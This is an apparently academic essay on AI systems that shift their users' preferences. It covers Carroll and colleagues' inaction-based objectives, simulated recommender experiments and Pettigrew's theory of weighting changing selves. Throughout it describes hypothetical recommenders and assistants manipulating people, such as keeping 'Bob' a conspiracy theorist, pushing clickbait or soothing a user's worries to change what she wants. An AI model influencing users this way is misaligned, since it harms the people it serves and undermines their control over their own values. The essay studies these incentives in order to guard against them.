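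Carroll and colleagues list Parfit's book among the precedents for the initial objective, but present-aim theory supports that objective only at the first step. The young nobleman's present aims give him reason to sign the document, and his aims in middle age may give him reason to try to escape it. An assistant that followed the theory would replan from his current preferences and break the promise when he asked. The theory explains why the young man would want to bind his later self, but not why anyone should hold that later self to the promise.

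Critics also think it neglects the future. Thomas Nagel gave the example of someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but won't want to by then, and argued that acting on such a desire would be irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* replies that we can tie all reasons to current desires and still explain prudence, because people currently want things for their future. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports Parfit's complaint that desire-based theories of reasons can't explain why future reasons seem to have authority now. Shemmer thinks this is only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have such authority.

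For any desire about the future, including the persimmon case, Bricker asks whether the person wants the thing only on condition that they still want it when the time comes. Someone who orders dessert before a huge meal usually wants it on that condition, so taking the dessert away when they are too full to enjoy it doesn't frustrate their earlier desire. But Bricker also describes an author who has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece and winning posthumous fame. As he finishes it, he falls fatally ill, and on his deathbed he calmly decides that he no longer cares about fame and doesn't want to publish. If someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the decision to this changed man, he would have said "definitely not!" His earlier desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it, so it conflicts with his later one.

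This removes one objection to the initial objective. If Alice wanted jazz only for as long as she liked it, an assistant that plays jazz after she has lost interest isn't following her initial preferences correctly, because her scores at the start should have depended on what she would enjoy later. Her instruction about unhealthy food is different, because she gave it specifically for occasions when she would want to break it. But even when a desire was unconditional, we know only that it conflicts with the later one, not which should take priority, so the dying author may still be entitled to keep his manuscript in a drawer.

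The best argument for following a person's earlier preferences comes from precommitment, where people deliberately restrict their own later choices. The standard example gives Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) its title. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Elster treated this as a rational way for people to deal with their own predictable irrationality. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in the 1980s, collected everyday examples, such as people who ask their friends to refuse them cigarettes. He also pointed out that outsiders face a hard choice between the earlier and later requests. If a woman asks her doctor to withhold anaesthesia during labour and then begs for it, it isn't obvious that the first request expresses what she really wants.

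Ulysses is an easy case because the change was temporary. He wanted the crew to refuse to untie him, disagreed only while he was at the mast, and could be glad of their refusal once the ship had passed the Sirens. If Alice wants a burger because she has skipped lunch, and will be annoyed with herself tomorrow, her assistant can refuse on the same grounds. The nobleman's change may last for the rest of his life, so there may be no later self who thanks his wife. The change may also be reasonable. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children. As with Harman's young mother, each of his preferences may be reasonable at the time he holds it, so his younger self can't claim, as Ulysses could, to be protecting him from a mistake.

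An earlier self therefore has the strongest claim when they asked to be bound, limited the request to particular choices, and expected a temporary lapse rather than a lasting change of mind. (The nobleman's wife might also keep her promise for the sake of the peasants, but that reason doesn't depend on his younger self's authority over him.) An assistant could apply this by letting Alice cancel her rule about unhealthy food with a day's notice. She couldn't get a burger tonight just because she was hungry, but if she had changed her mind, she would only have to wait until tomorrow. The delay wouldn't protect her from an assistant that had spent months soothing her worries, because by then she would cancel the rule calmly and still want the burger the next day.

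## Measuring against what would have happened without the system

A day's delay can protect Alice from a craving, but not from an assistant that has spent months changing what she wants. To guard against that, a developer needs some idea of what she would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define three objectives that use the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, for this comparison. One uses it to choose whose preferences count, and the other two use it to rule out policies.

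### The preferences a person would have had

The natural shifts objective judges each step by the preferences the person would have held at that point if the AI had always done nothing. If those preferences are uncertain, it averages over the possibilities:

$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

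These probabilities don't depend on what the AI actually does, so it can't gain by choosing the preferences it is judged by. Those preferences can still change over time, which the initial objective doesn't allow. If Alice's doctor tells her that an occasional burger is fine, her new view counts because she would have heard this without the assistant. If the assistant soothes her worries, it is still judged by the preferences she would have if she were still worried.

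If the system does nothing, Bob stays in his natural state, so every step is judged by the preferences he has in that state. The system therefore leaves him alone, as it did under the initial objective.

The objective also helps if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so influenced Bob judges the first step and natural Bob judges the rest. The best three-step plan shows him content once and then stops, scoring +120. Doing nothing throughout scores −80, and showing him content at every step scores −100. Under the best plan Bob recovers one step late, whereas under the initial objective the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist.

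This result requires the system to keep the baseline it calculated at the start. If it replans at every step and recalculates the natural course from Bob's current state, it always evaluates the next action by influenced Bob's preferences, so it shows him content forever.

Even evaluating outcomes by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant doesn't protect him. Without the assistant, he would keep his ambition and write nothing, so every step is evaluated by his ambitious preferences. Although that standard is fixed, the assistant can still influence Derek, so it encourages him to become the poet he will hate being, just as it did under the initial objective.

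### Two early attempts in simulation

Two papers from 2022 tried versions of this idea on simulated recommender systems. In the first, Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict how a new recommender would change its users before anyone deployed it. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to estimate a user's current preferences and simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

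They then needed a standard for judging the predicted changes. Their ideal was the way people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over how they changed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random. They trained a new recommender to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 V_{\text{start}} + \nu_2 V_{\text{random}}\right]$$

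Each $V$ is the total value of the items the user chose. $V_{\text{now}}$ values each item by the preferences the user has when choosing it, $V_{\text{start}}$ by their initial preferences, and $V_{\text{random}}$ by the preferences they would have had by then if recommendations had been random. The objective is therefore a weighted sum of the real-time, initial and natural shifts objectives, which had equal weight in the experiments.

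The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users. The long-horizon recommenders planned for the whole interaction, and only the last one used the new objective.

| Whose preferences judge | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
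| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users would have found its recommendations worthless by their original preferences. The new objective fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight. The new recommender's higher total is weak evidence that users were better off, because that total is what it was designed to maximise.

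A recommender trained only on the network's imitations of users scored 15.52 with the simulated users themselves, almost as much as one trained on them directly. The network's estimates ranked the two kinds of recommender correctly, but they put the total for an ordinary long-horizon recommender at 7.17, about twice its true value of 3.36. The researchers had designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting people's preferences.

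The other paper starts from the idea that some parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what we want for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give political beliefs as a possible example. Their system evaluates each action as if the delicate part would develop as it would after some default action. In symbols, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

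$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{total reward if the AI does } a \text{ but } Z \text{ develops as it would after } \bar{a}\,\right]$$

where $Z$ is the delicate part and $\bar{a}$ is the default action.

They illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate, the agent plans as though the person will stay put, so pushing has no benefit in its plan and it goes the long way. It still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

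This method goes further than the natural shifts objective, because the system also predicts people's behaviour from the preferences they would have had. It therefore can't gain by keeping someone in a state where their behaviour is convenient for it, as the cooking robot did by stopping its partner from handling onions. But beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity the system maximises, because researchers would have to observe someone living with the effects of one action while their preferences developed as they would have after another.

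Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which changes their preferences even if the recommender isn't rewarded for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is enough only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

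Their results also cast doubt on using random recommendations to represent having no system, since these caused some drift too. In the other paper's simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. The "natural" course in these experiments was therefore partly an effect of the random recommender.

### Forbidding any influence

If removing the incentive isn't enough, a developer can forbid the influence itself. The constrained real-time objective maximises the sum of real-time scores, $U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)$, but only among policies that leave the evolution of the person's evaluative states as it would have been:

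$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The preferences of Bob's later selves can no longer outweigh natural Bob's, because the system may not create those selves. The constraint allows only two fixed three-step plans. The system can do nothing three times, for +30, or do nothing twice and then show him content, for −80. The constraint allows the second plan because it ignores the state that the last action produces. The system chooses the first plan because it scores higher. If Bob is already influenced at the start, the system has to let him recover, even though he scores its first refusal to show him content at −100.

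The constraint also stops the assistant from turning Derek into a poet when he would still have time to be unhappy about it. But it rules out welcome influence too. If half of new cyclists would lose interest within a year, a coach who reduces that to a third breaks the constraint, even if every cyclist is grateful. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the objective leaves the system with nothing to do. Real products would have the same problem, since almost anything they do changes people slightly. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far and how fast preferences move from a baseline instead of forbidding all movement.

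The constraint is strict, but it doesn't guarantee that the system leaves each person's preferences alone, because it compares probabilities. Suppose half of all cyclists would lose interest without a coach. A coach could then meet the constraint by tossing a coin for each cyclist and talking them out of the sport if it lands heads. About half would still lose interest, but the coach would have determined which ones.

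### Asking every self to agree

The third objective permits influence, provided that no self objects. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the self in state $\theta$ judges every step. A policy has unambiguous desirability if every reachable self rates it at least as high as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

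Inaction always passes this test, so at least one policy does. The AI must choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. Carroll and colleagues call the two requirements together ParetoUD. They based it on a condition from game theory that nobody should do worse by joining a deal than by staying out of it.

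In Bob's case, each step of conspiracy content gives natural Bob 110 points less than inaction would, so he objects to any policy that might show it. Only inaction passes. It gives influenced Bob −300 over three steps, but he has no complaint under this test because he would have had −300 without the system. The result is the same whichever state Bob starts in.

Carroll and colleagues use the case of Taylor to show that ParetoUD can permit influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to become either.

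| | Leave Taylor stuck | Persuade Taylor to cook | Persuade Taylor to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor's score | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cook Taylor's score | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Teacher Taylor's score | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best for all three selves, since the cook and the teacher each prefer their own career. But all three agree that staying stuck is worst, so both kinds of persuasion pass. Both are Pareto efficient, because switching from one to the other would make some self worse off, whereas leaving Taylor stuck is not. ParetoUD therefore requires the AI to promote one of the careers but doesn't determine which.

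Choosing between the careers by coin toss would also satisfy ParetoUD, and so would sending every undecided user into teaching because the developer sells teacher training. Carroll and colleagues suggest replacing the arbitrary choice with a fairer rule for dividing the gains among selves, but many such rules would require comparing one self's scores with another's, which ParetoUD avoids.

### The debate about nudges

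Governments face a similar question when they nudge people, which means steering their choices through how the options are presented, without removing any. For example, a cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudges in 2008, wanted them to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes this to mean that the person would approve afterwards if they had all the evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

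In 2019 Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can cause people to approve of it. Suppose the government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. But they are glad only because the nudge changed their values. The final objective has the same weakness.

Pettigrew argues that an obvious repair, requiring approval both before and after the change, also fails. For two cases, Pettigrew gives numbers for how much a person values each life before and after adopting.

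| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after | 8 | 12 |

The repair blocks the nudge in the Happy Parent case because the person objects beforehand. But in the Unhappy Parent case, they prefer parenthood both before and after, so the repair allows the nudge. They end up with a life they value at 12, whereas without the nudge they would have had one they valued at 120. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for them to stay child-free with a slight regret.

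His own test uses the same two moments, but at each one the person evaluates an outcome by a weighted average of the values they hold at different times in their life. Suppose that before adopting, they give three quarters of the weight to their present values and the rest to their future values. Parenthood then scores 38 against 12 for the happy parent, and 99 against 120 for the unhappy one.

| Test | Happy Parent | Unhappy Parent |
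|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | allows the nudge | allows the nudge |
| Approval before and after, by each self's own values | forbids it | allows it |
| Approval before and after, by weighted averages | allows it | forbids it |

The Happy Parent nudge, the kind of case that prompted the objection to Thaler and Sunstein, therefore passes Pettigrew's test. The weights matter little, because the happy parent's 128 is so large that the nudge passes if the future self gets just over a thirtieth of the total weight. The result does depend on 128 and 12 being measurements on the same scale, although different selves supplied them.

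Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test to longer interactions. In these two cases, however, it gives the same answers as the version Pettigrew rejects, because it uses each self's own scores. In the Unhappy Parent case, ParetoUD would even require the nudge, since both selves prefer its result. Carroll and colleagues find a similar result for the man whose assistant can get him to drink enough water by making him anxious. ParetoUD recommends doing so, because even his anxious self would rather drink two units than one.

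Rejecting this result is hard to reconcile with the earlier judgment, which seemed right, that a system should do nothing if both of a person's selves prefer inaction, even when influence would raise their scores. In both cases every self agrees, and the only objection to what they want comes from comparing the selves. One consistent position is that an AI needs every self's agreement before it influences someone, but that their agreement isn't always enough.

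Pettigrew also discusses people who, like Taylor, haven't made up their minds. He thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would have reached the same conclusion themselves. Otherwise a powerful body is deciding what its citizens will value, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. ParetoUD has no such condition, and a company whose assistant advises millions of undecided people would have similar power.

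### What counts as doing nothing

We can apply all three objectives only if we know what inaction is. When Alice asks for a burger, an assistant that does nothing has in effect refused, so inaction gives worried Alice what she wants. ParetoUD then requires the assistant to keep refusing, because worried Alice would object to the order. If the food arrived automatically unless the assistant cancelled it, ParetoUD would forbid cancelling, because hungry Alice would object.

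Products already in daily use make this harder. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with a feed in order of posting, with other recommenders, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction, and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal. Take the earlier numbers, where the trusting reader gives clickbait 3 and news 2, the disillusioned reader gives them 0 and 1, and trust never returns. Over ten steps, the optimal policies are:

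| Objective | If news is the default | If clickbait is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | clickbait throughout | clickbait once, then news |
| Constrained real-time | news, then clickbait at the last step | clickbait once, then news |
| ParetoUD | news throughout | clickbait throughout |

Here ParetoUD preserves the default, because one of the two readers objects to any departure from it. More strangely, when clickbait is the default, the constrained objective forces the system to disillusion the reader at the first step, because that would have happened anyway.

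Developers must also decide when the hypothetical inaction begins. Suppose that years of using the system have permanently turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the inaction starts today, he stays influenced, and natural Bob is no longer reachable. Every step is then judged by influenced Bob's preferences under the natural shifts objective, no policy can break the constraint, and there is no natural Bob to object under ParetoUD. Under all three objectives, the best policy is to show Bob constant conspiracy content. To avoid this, a developer would have to start the baseline before Bob first used the system and estimate what his preferences would be now without it.

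Researchers could withhold the product from a randomly chosen control group to help estimate what people in general would have been like without it. But withdrawing it from people who already rely on it wouldn't reveal this, since losing a daily companion is likely to change them too.

Even if we could work out the natural course exactly, it might be bad. Suppose Bob's friends will convert him after the first step unless somebody intervenes. Under the natural shifts and constrained objectives, the system leaves him alone for one step and then shows him content for the rest of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing people for the better may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The best argument for the natural course is that the developer didn't choose it, which matters if we distrust developers with that much power over what people want. But other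 companies and advertisers may have heavily influenced it.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define, but they still find the concept useful for analysing systems in theory. They argue that developers should be more careful about influence where the concept is especially hard to apply. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell the developer of an existing feed which baseline to use.

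### A veto for every reachable self

Another problem with ParetoUD is that any reachable self can block a policy, however unlikely that self is. Suppose Taylor's assistant could also pester them for weeks, with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving them so bitter that they would score any career advice at −1. Bitter Taylor is then reachable and vetoes even gentle encouragement, which would never have made them bitter. Any loss to bitter Taylor, even a single point, is enough to block a policy, however much the other selves would gain.

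If the developer removes the assistant's ability to pester, Taylor can no longer become bitter Taylor, so the veto disappears. A less capable assistant may therefore do more for Taylor than a more capable one. The developer could instead ignore very unlikely selves, but would then have to decide which selves count, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system can do nothing that every self would accept, its developers should consider whether to build it at all. This is convincing for Bob, whose system can only show him conspiracy content. It is less convincing for Taylor, because the objection there is to pestering and the remedy is to remove that feature.

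The veto can also be too weak, because unambiguous desirability compares total scores. Suppose Bob's system also sorts his email, which both of his selves value at +200 a step. Showing him conspiracy content at every step lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points a step, but he is still 90 points a step better off than with no system. This policy therefore passes the test, and it is Pareto efficient because it is influenced Bob's favourite. A product that is more useful in other ways can include more unwelcome influence and still pass.

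A developer could prevent this by comparing the product with and without each feature. Natural Bob would then accept the email sorting and veto the conspiracy content, and the developer could build the system with only the email sorting.

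## Weighing earlier and later selves together

A developer could give each self a weight and let one self's gains offset another's losses, whereas ParetoUD gives every self a veto. Pettigrew develops the idea of weighting selves at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about people who make decisions for themselves.

In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects that after some time in the police she would come to value that life highly.

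### A person as a group

Pettigrew treats Aneri as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. He compares her to a corporation in which the present self is chief executive, decides on everyone's behalf, and then hands the job to the next self. In a later essay, Pettigrew points out that the idea isn't new, since Hume and, on some readings, Buddhist doctrine deny that a person is a single unchanging individual.

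Aneri should choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a, s)$$

Here $s$ is one way her life might go, including what she would value at each time, and $P_a(s)$ is the probability she now gives to that life if she chooses $a$. $U_{s,i}(a, s)$ is how much her self at time $t_i$ in that life values it, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights within each life add up to 1.

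Suppose Aneri's present self values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, and that after joining the police she would value police work at 10. Working in conservation would not change her values. If we ignore her past and give her present self weight $\alpha$ and her later self weight $1-\alpha$, police work gets $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ and conservation gets 5. She should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7.

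The formula averages the values of a person's different selves but uses only her present self's beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs are her best attempt at that. If she decided by her present values alone, however, her other selves would have grounds for complaint.

### Why an average

The argument for averaging is that a compromise shouldn't be further from the group members' views than it has to be. Suppose three friends value the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and darts at 6, 9 and 3. Somebody proposes 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as the group's values. Changing the 1 to a 4 brings the proposal closer to all three friends' views, so the original can't be a good compromise.

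Pettigrew measures closeness by ordinary straight-line distance, which he derives from five conditions. One is that the distance between two people shouldn't change when they consider a new outcome and value it equally. He then uses a theorem, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, that if a compromise isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every member of the group, and that this is never true of a weighted average.

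The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It even allows a weight of 1 for one self and 0 for all the others. If that one self is Bob's first, we get the initial objective again. The theorem also assumes that everyone's numbers are already on a common scale.

Averaging can also overrule a unanimous group. Maura and Noni are thinking of seeing a film that is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura values the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% sure that the film is the kind they like, so each expects a value of 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home. But the average of their values is −1 whichever film it is, so averaging favours staying at home. Pettigrew doesn't think a group has to respect this kind of agreement, because it is superficial. Maura and Noni agree on going only because they disagree about both which film it is and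 which kind they like.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights, but he describes several considerations that a person might use to set them. One is the sacrifices that past selves made. Here he disagrees with the philosopher Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to decide anything on the basis of what we wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine, the former musician, got her place to study physics partly because her younger selves stayed in to study while their friends went out. If they made real sacrifices, she should give their wishes some weight, much as she would if a grandmother had given up her own interests to educate her. But it isn't a sacrifice if they did it to get something in return, so a past self can't gain influence over later decisions by giving things up for that purpose.

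For future selves, he follows Parfit in giving more weight to those that share more memories, beliefs and experiences with the present self. He also suggests giving more weight to selves with similar values, counting only values that bear on the decision.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory provides little practical guidance. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity before he loses interest in giving, and he can justify this by favouring his present values. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to prefer charity once she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Pettigrew's theory would allow us to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better, but would not require it. Burri recommends the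 book anyway, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

### Bob with weights

Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at +30 and constant conspiracy content at −300, while influenced Bob scores inaction at −300 and constant conspiracy content at +300. Which option has the higher combined score therefore depends on how much weight each self gets.

In Pettigrew's formula, the only selves who count towards the value of a life are those who exist in it. If the system does nothing, influenced Bob never exists, and the value is natural Bob's +30. If it always shows content, both selves exist. With weight $w$ for natural Bob, the value is

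$$-300w + 300(1-w) = 300 - 600w$$

which is more than 30 when $w$ is below 0.45.

Suppose instead that both selves always count, whether or not they come to exist, and that influenced Bob has weight $v$. Showing content is then worth $600v - 300$ and doing nothing is worth $30 - 330v$. Showing content is better when $v$ is above 11/31, or about 0.35. Mixing the two actions never beats both of these policies under either rule.

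Equal weights reduce the first self's share as the interaction gets longer, so they are less neutral than they may seem. If the self at each step has the same weight and only existing selves count, natural Bob gets a third of the weight under constant influence, and the value is +100. Over ten steps he gets only a tenth of the weight. The real-time objective gives the same total as equal weighting at every horizon, because a self who gives every step the same score contributes the same amount whether it judges one step in full or all $H$ steps with weight $1/H$. The real-time objective's treatment of Bob is therefore equivalent to an equal-weight vote among his selves, in which his first self counts for less the longer he uses the product.

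### Which selves count

Carroll and colleagues ask whether an objective should consider selves who could have existed but never did, and leave the question open. There is a good case for ignoring these possible selves. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist discusses someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. He argues that a life should be judged by how you would feel about it if you led it, not by how you would have felt about it while leading a different one.

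Pettigrew supports the same conclusion with an example in which you choose between two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate whichever menu you choose, but you should obviously choose the first, because you will love the sorbet.

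This reasoning is much less attractive when an AI chooses the pill. Take the earlier case in which both selves agree that the AI should do nothing, but the changed self rates each step 20 points higher. If the AI influences the person once and then does nothing for two steps, the original self scores the interaction 10 and the changed self scores it 70, so the average with equal weights is 40. If the AI does nothing throughout, the changed self never exists, and only the original self's score of 15 counts. The AI should therefore change the person unless the original self has at least 11/12 of the weight, even though both selves would score inaction 5 points higher. If both selves counted whether or not the changed self came to exist, inaction would win at any weights.

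The rule also fails Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives. Constant content then keeps natural Bob, the only self who would object, from ever existing, so its value is +300 whatever the weights. Letting Bob recover is worth at most 30. The system would therefore keep him a conspiracy theorist even if the developer gave natural Bob the maximum allowed weight.

Pettigrew discusses a related problem he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose someone could either reform an oppressive society or learn to love it. Her past, present and future selves would each value the reformed society at 6. If she adapts instead, her past and present selves value the result at 2, but her future self values it at 18. With equal weights, adapting has the higher average, about 7.3 compared with 6. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous, which is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves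 whose values are far from the present self's.

That would protect Bob if he arrives in his natural state, since his two selves disagree almost completely. It wouldn't help him if he arrives influenced, for the reason just given. It might not help Alice either, because her assistant changes her gradually. If the assistant measures distance each week from who she is that week, next week's Alice is always close enough to count almost fully.

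Counting every possible self avoids these results, but then even selves as unlikely as bitter Taylor need a weight.

### What fixes the scale

The thresholds for Bob also depend on the scale of each self's scores. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the results change a lot.

| Influenced Bob's scores | Only existing selves count: influence wins if natural Bob's weight is | Both selves always count: influence wins if influenced Bob's weight is |
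|---|---|---|
| As given | below 0.45 | above 11/31 (about 0.35) |
| Divided by ten | never low enough | above 11/13 (about 0.85) |
| Both selves rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | never low enough | above 1/2 |

We usually measure how strongly someone wants something by asking what risks they would take for it. We give their worst outcome one number and their best outcome a higher one. If they are indifferent between some outcome and a 70% chance of the best (with the worst otherwise), that outcome gets a number 70% of the way from the lower to the higher. But we chose those two numbers arbitrarily, so we can't use this method to determine whether a point from natural Bob is worth as much as a point from influenced Bob.

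The last row of the table sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this apparently fair method because people could then change the value of what they have by using their imagination. If someone imagined a more horrible torture, his worst outcome would become worse, and a lemon ice cream would move up the scale. Pettigrew also considers a proposal by the economist John Harsanyi, in which we imagine being each person in each situation and rank the results. This requires us to empathise accurately with a self whose values are very different from ours, and we can't do that in the cases that trouble us most.

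Another idea is to find something whose value hasn't changed. Aneri may like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after joining the police as before, with a slight preference for chocolate. The difference between the two flavours is then worth the same to both selves, which gives their scales a common unit. It doesn't give them a common zero, because every complete outcome also includes her job, which she now values differently.

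If both of Bob's selves always count, their totals need only a common unit to be compared, because adding 100 to both of influenced Bob's totals raises the two policies' scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If only existing selves count, the same addition raises only the score of the policy that creates influenced Bob, which can change the ranking. Pettigrew's rule counts only existing selves, so it also needs a common zero, as the real-time objective did.

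His solution is to have people compare how much their opinion of an option has changed over time with how differently they rated two options at one time. For example, influenced Bob might report that his opinion of being left alone has fallen by as much as the gap between his natural self's ratings of being left alone and of constant conspiracy content. That gap was 330 points, so his total for being left alone must now be $30 - 330 = -300$. A similar judgement about the conspiracy content would determine the rest of his scale.

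Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, and it may be for Aneri. But Bob can make the comparison from memory only after he has changed, and the system needs the answer before deciding whether to change him. It could ask other people who have already become conspiracy theorists, but it would have to assume that they remember their old values accurately and that Bob would change as they did. Bob also has a reason to exaggerate once he knows that his answer affects what he gets.

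### Choices that replace the chooser

Some philosophers doubt that people can weigh such choices. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that people can't choose rationally in the ordinary way when a decision will transform them, because it will replace beliefs and desires they would use to make it. L. A. Paul added in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't evaluate some experiences in advance. If they can't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, they can't put a value on it beforehand.

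The group of selves partly answers Ullmann-Margalit, since it includes the person before and after the change. But which selves are in the group depends on what the person decides, so there is still no single set of values that stays fixed across the options.

Pettigrew answers Paul by treating future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. A prospective parent can estimate them from the experience of people who have had children. Paul replies that deferring to strangers in this way about one's own life is inauthentic. Pettigrew thinks the approach requires less deference than Paul suggests, because the evidence usually supports a range of estimates and the person may adopt any of them.

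An AI company might have records of thousands of people who went through a similar change, so it could make better estimates than Bob. That would reduce the ignorance Paul describes, but make her complaint about deferring to strangers more pressing. Ullmann-Margalit's problem would remain even with perfect estimates, as it does in Bob's case.

### Weights that move with the present

If the present self always gets extra weight, the weight on each day's self changes as time passes. Suppose Aneri gives today's self a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.4. On Monday she is offered ten chocolates on Tuesday, worth 5 to her, or thirteen on Wednesday, worth 5.2, so she prefers to wait. By Tuesday the ten are worth 10 and the thirteen only 6.5, so she prefers the ten. If she were originally due to get the ten, she would pay a little on Monday to swap them for the thirteen and a little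 more on Tuesday to swap back.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that weighting selves by psychological connection produces this pattern. We forget much in the next hour, but little more between a year from now and an hour after that, so the weights fall steeply at first and then level off. Pettigrew accepts that someone with these weights can be exploited but denies that this makes them irrational. They may never face that pair of offers, and no other preferences would serve both Monday's and Tuesday's selves better in every situation. Fixed equal weights would prevent the reversal, but people would then have to decide on behalf of distant selves they barely recognise.

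His first reply is weaker when a company controls the offers, because it can learn when its users' preferences reverse and charge them for both swaps. Shifting weights also make a system abandon its plans. Suppose both of Bob's selves always count, and whichever is present gets 0.7 of the weight. A system that starts with natural Bob plans to do nothing, and to go back to doing nothing if a glitch shows him conspiracy content. When the glitch happens, influenced Bob gets the 0.7 and the system keeps showing him more. Fixing the weights at the start would prevent this, but if Bob was already influenced at that point, his influenced self would keep 0.7 of the weight even after he recovered.

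### Counting later selves twice

People usually care about their own future already. Suppose Alice's present score for a plan is half her concern for today, $u$, and half her concern for how her later self will value it, $L$. A developer who gives the two selves equal weight then gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}L\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}L = \tfrac{1}{4}u + \tfrac{3}{4}L$$

so the later self has three quarters of the influence instead of half.

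This should not happen if, as Pettigrew proposes, the average includes only what each self values at a time, and not the "decision-making" utilities that come out of the averaging. Alice could perhaps tell the two apart by introspection, but a developer who infers her values from her choices can't easily do so, because each choice reflects everything she considered when making it, including her future.

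### When an AI does the weighing

Pettigrew argues for favouring the present self largely on the grounds that people shouldn't have to feel alienated from their own decisions. An AI isn't one of Bob's selves, so it can't favour any of them on those grounds. If it gives his present self extra weight, the reason has to be that Bob is entitled to run his own life.

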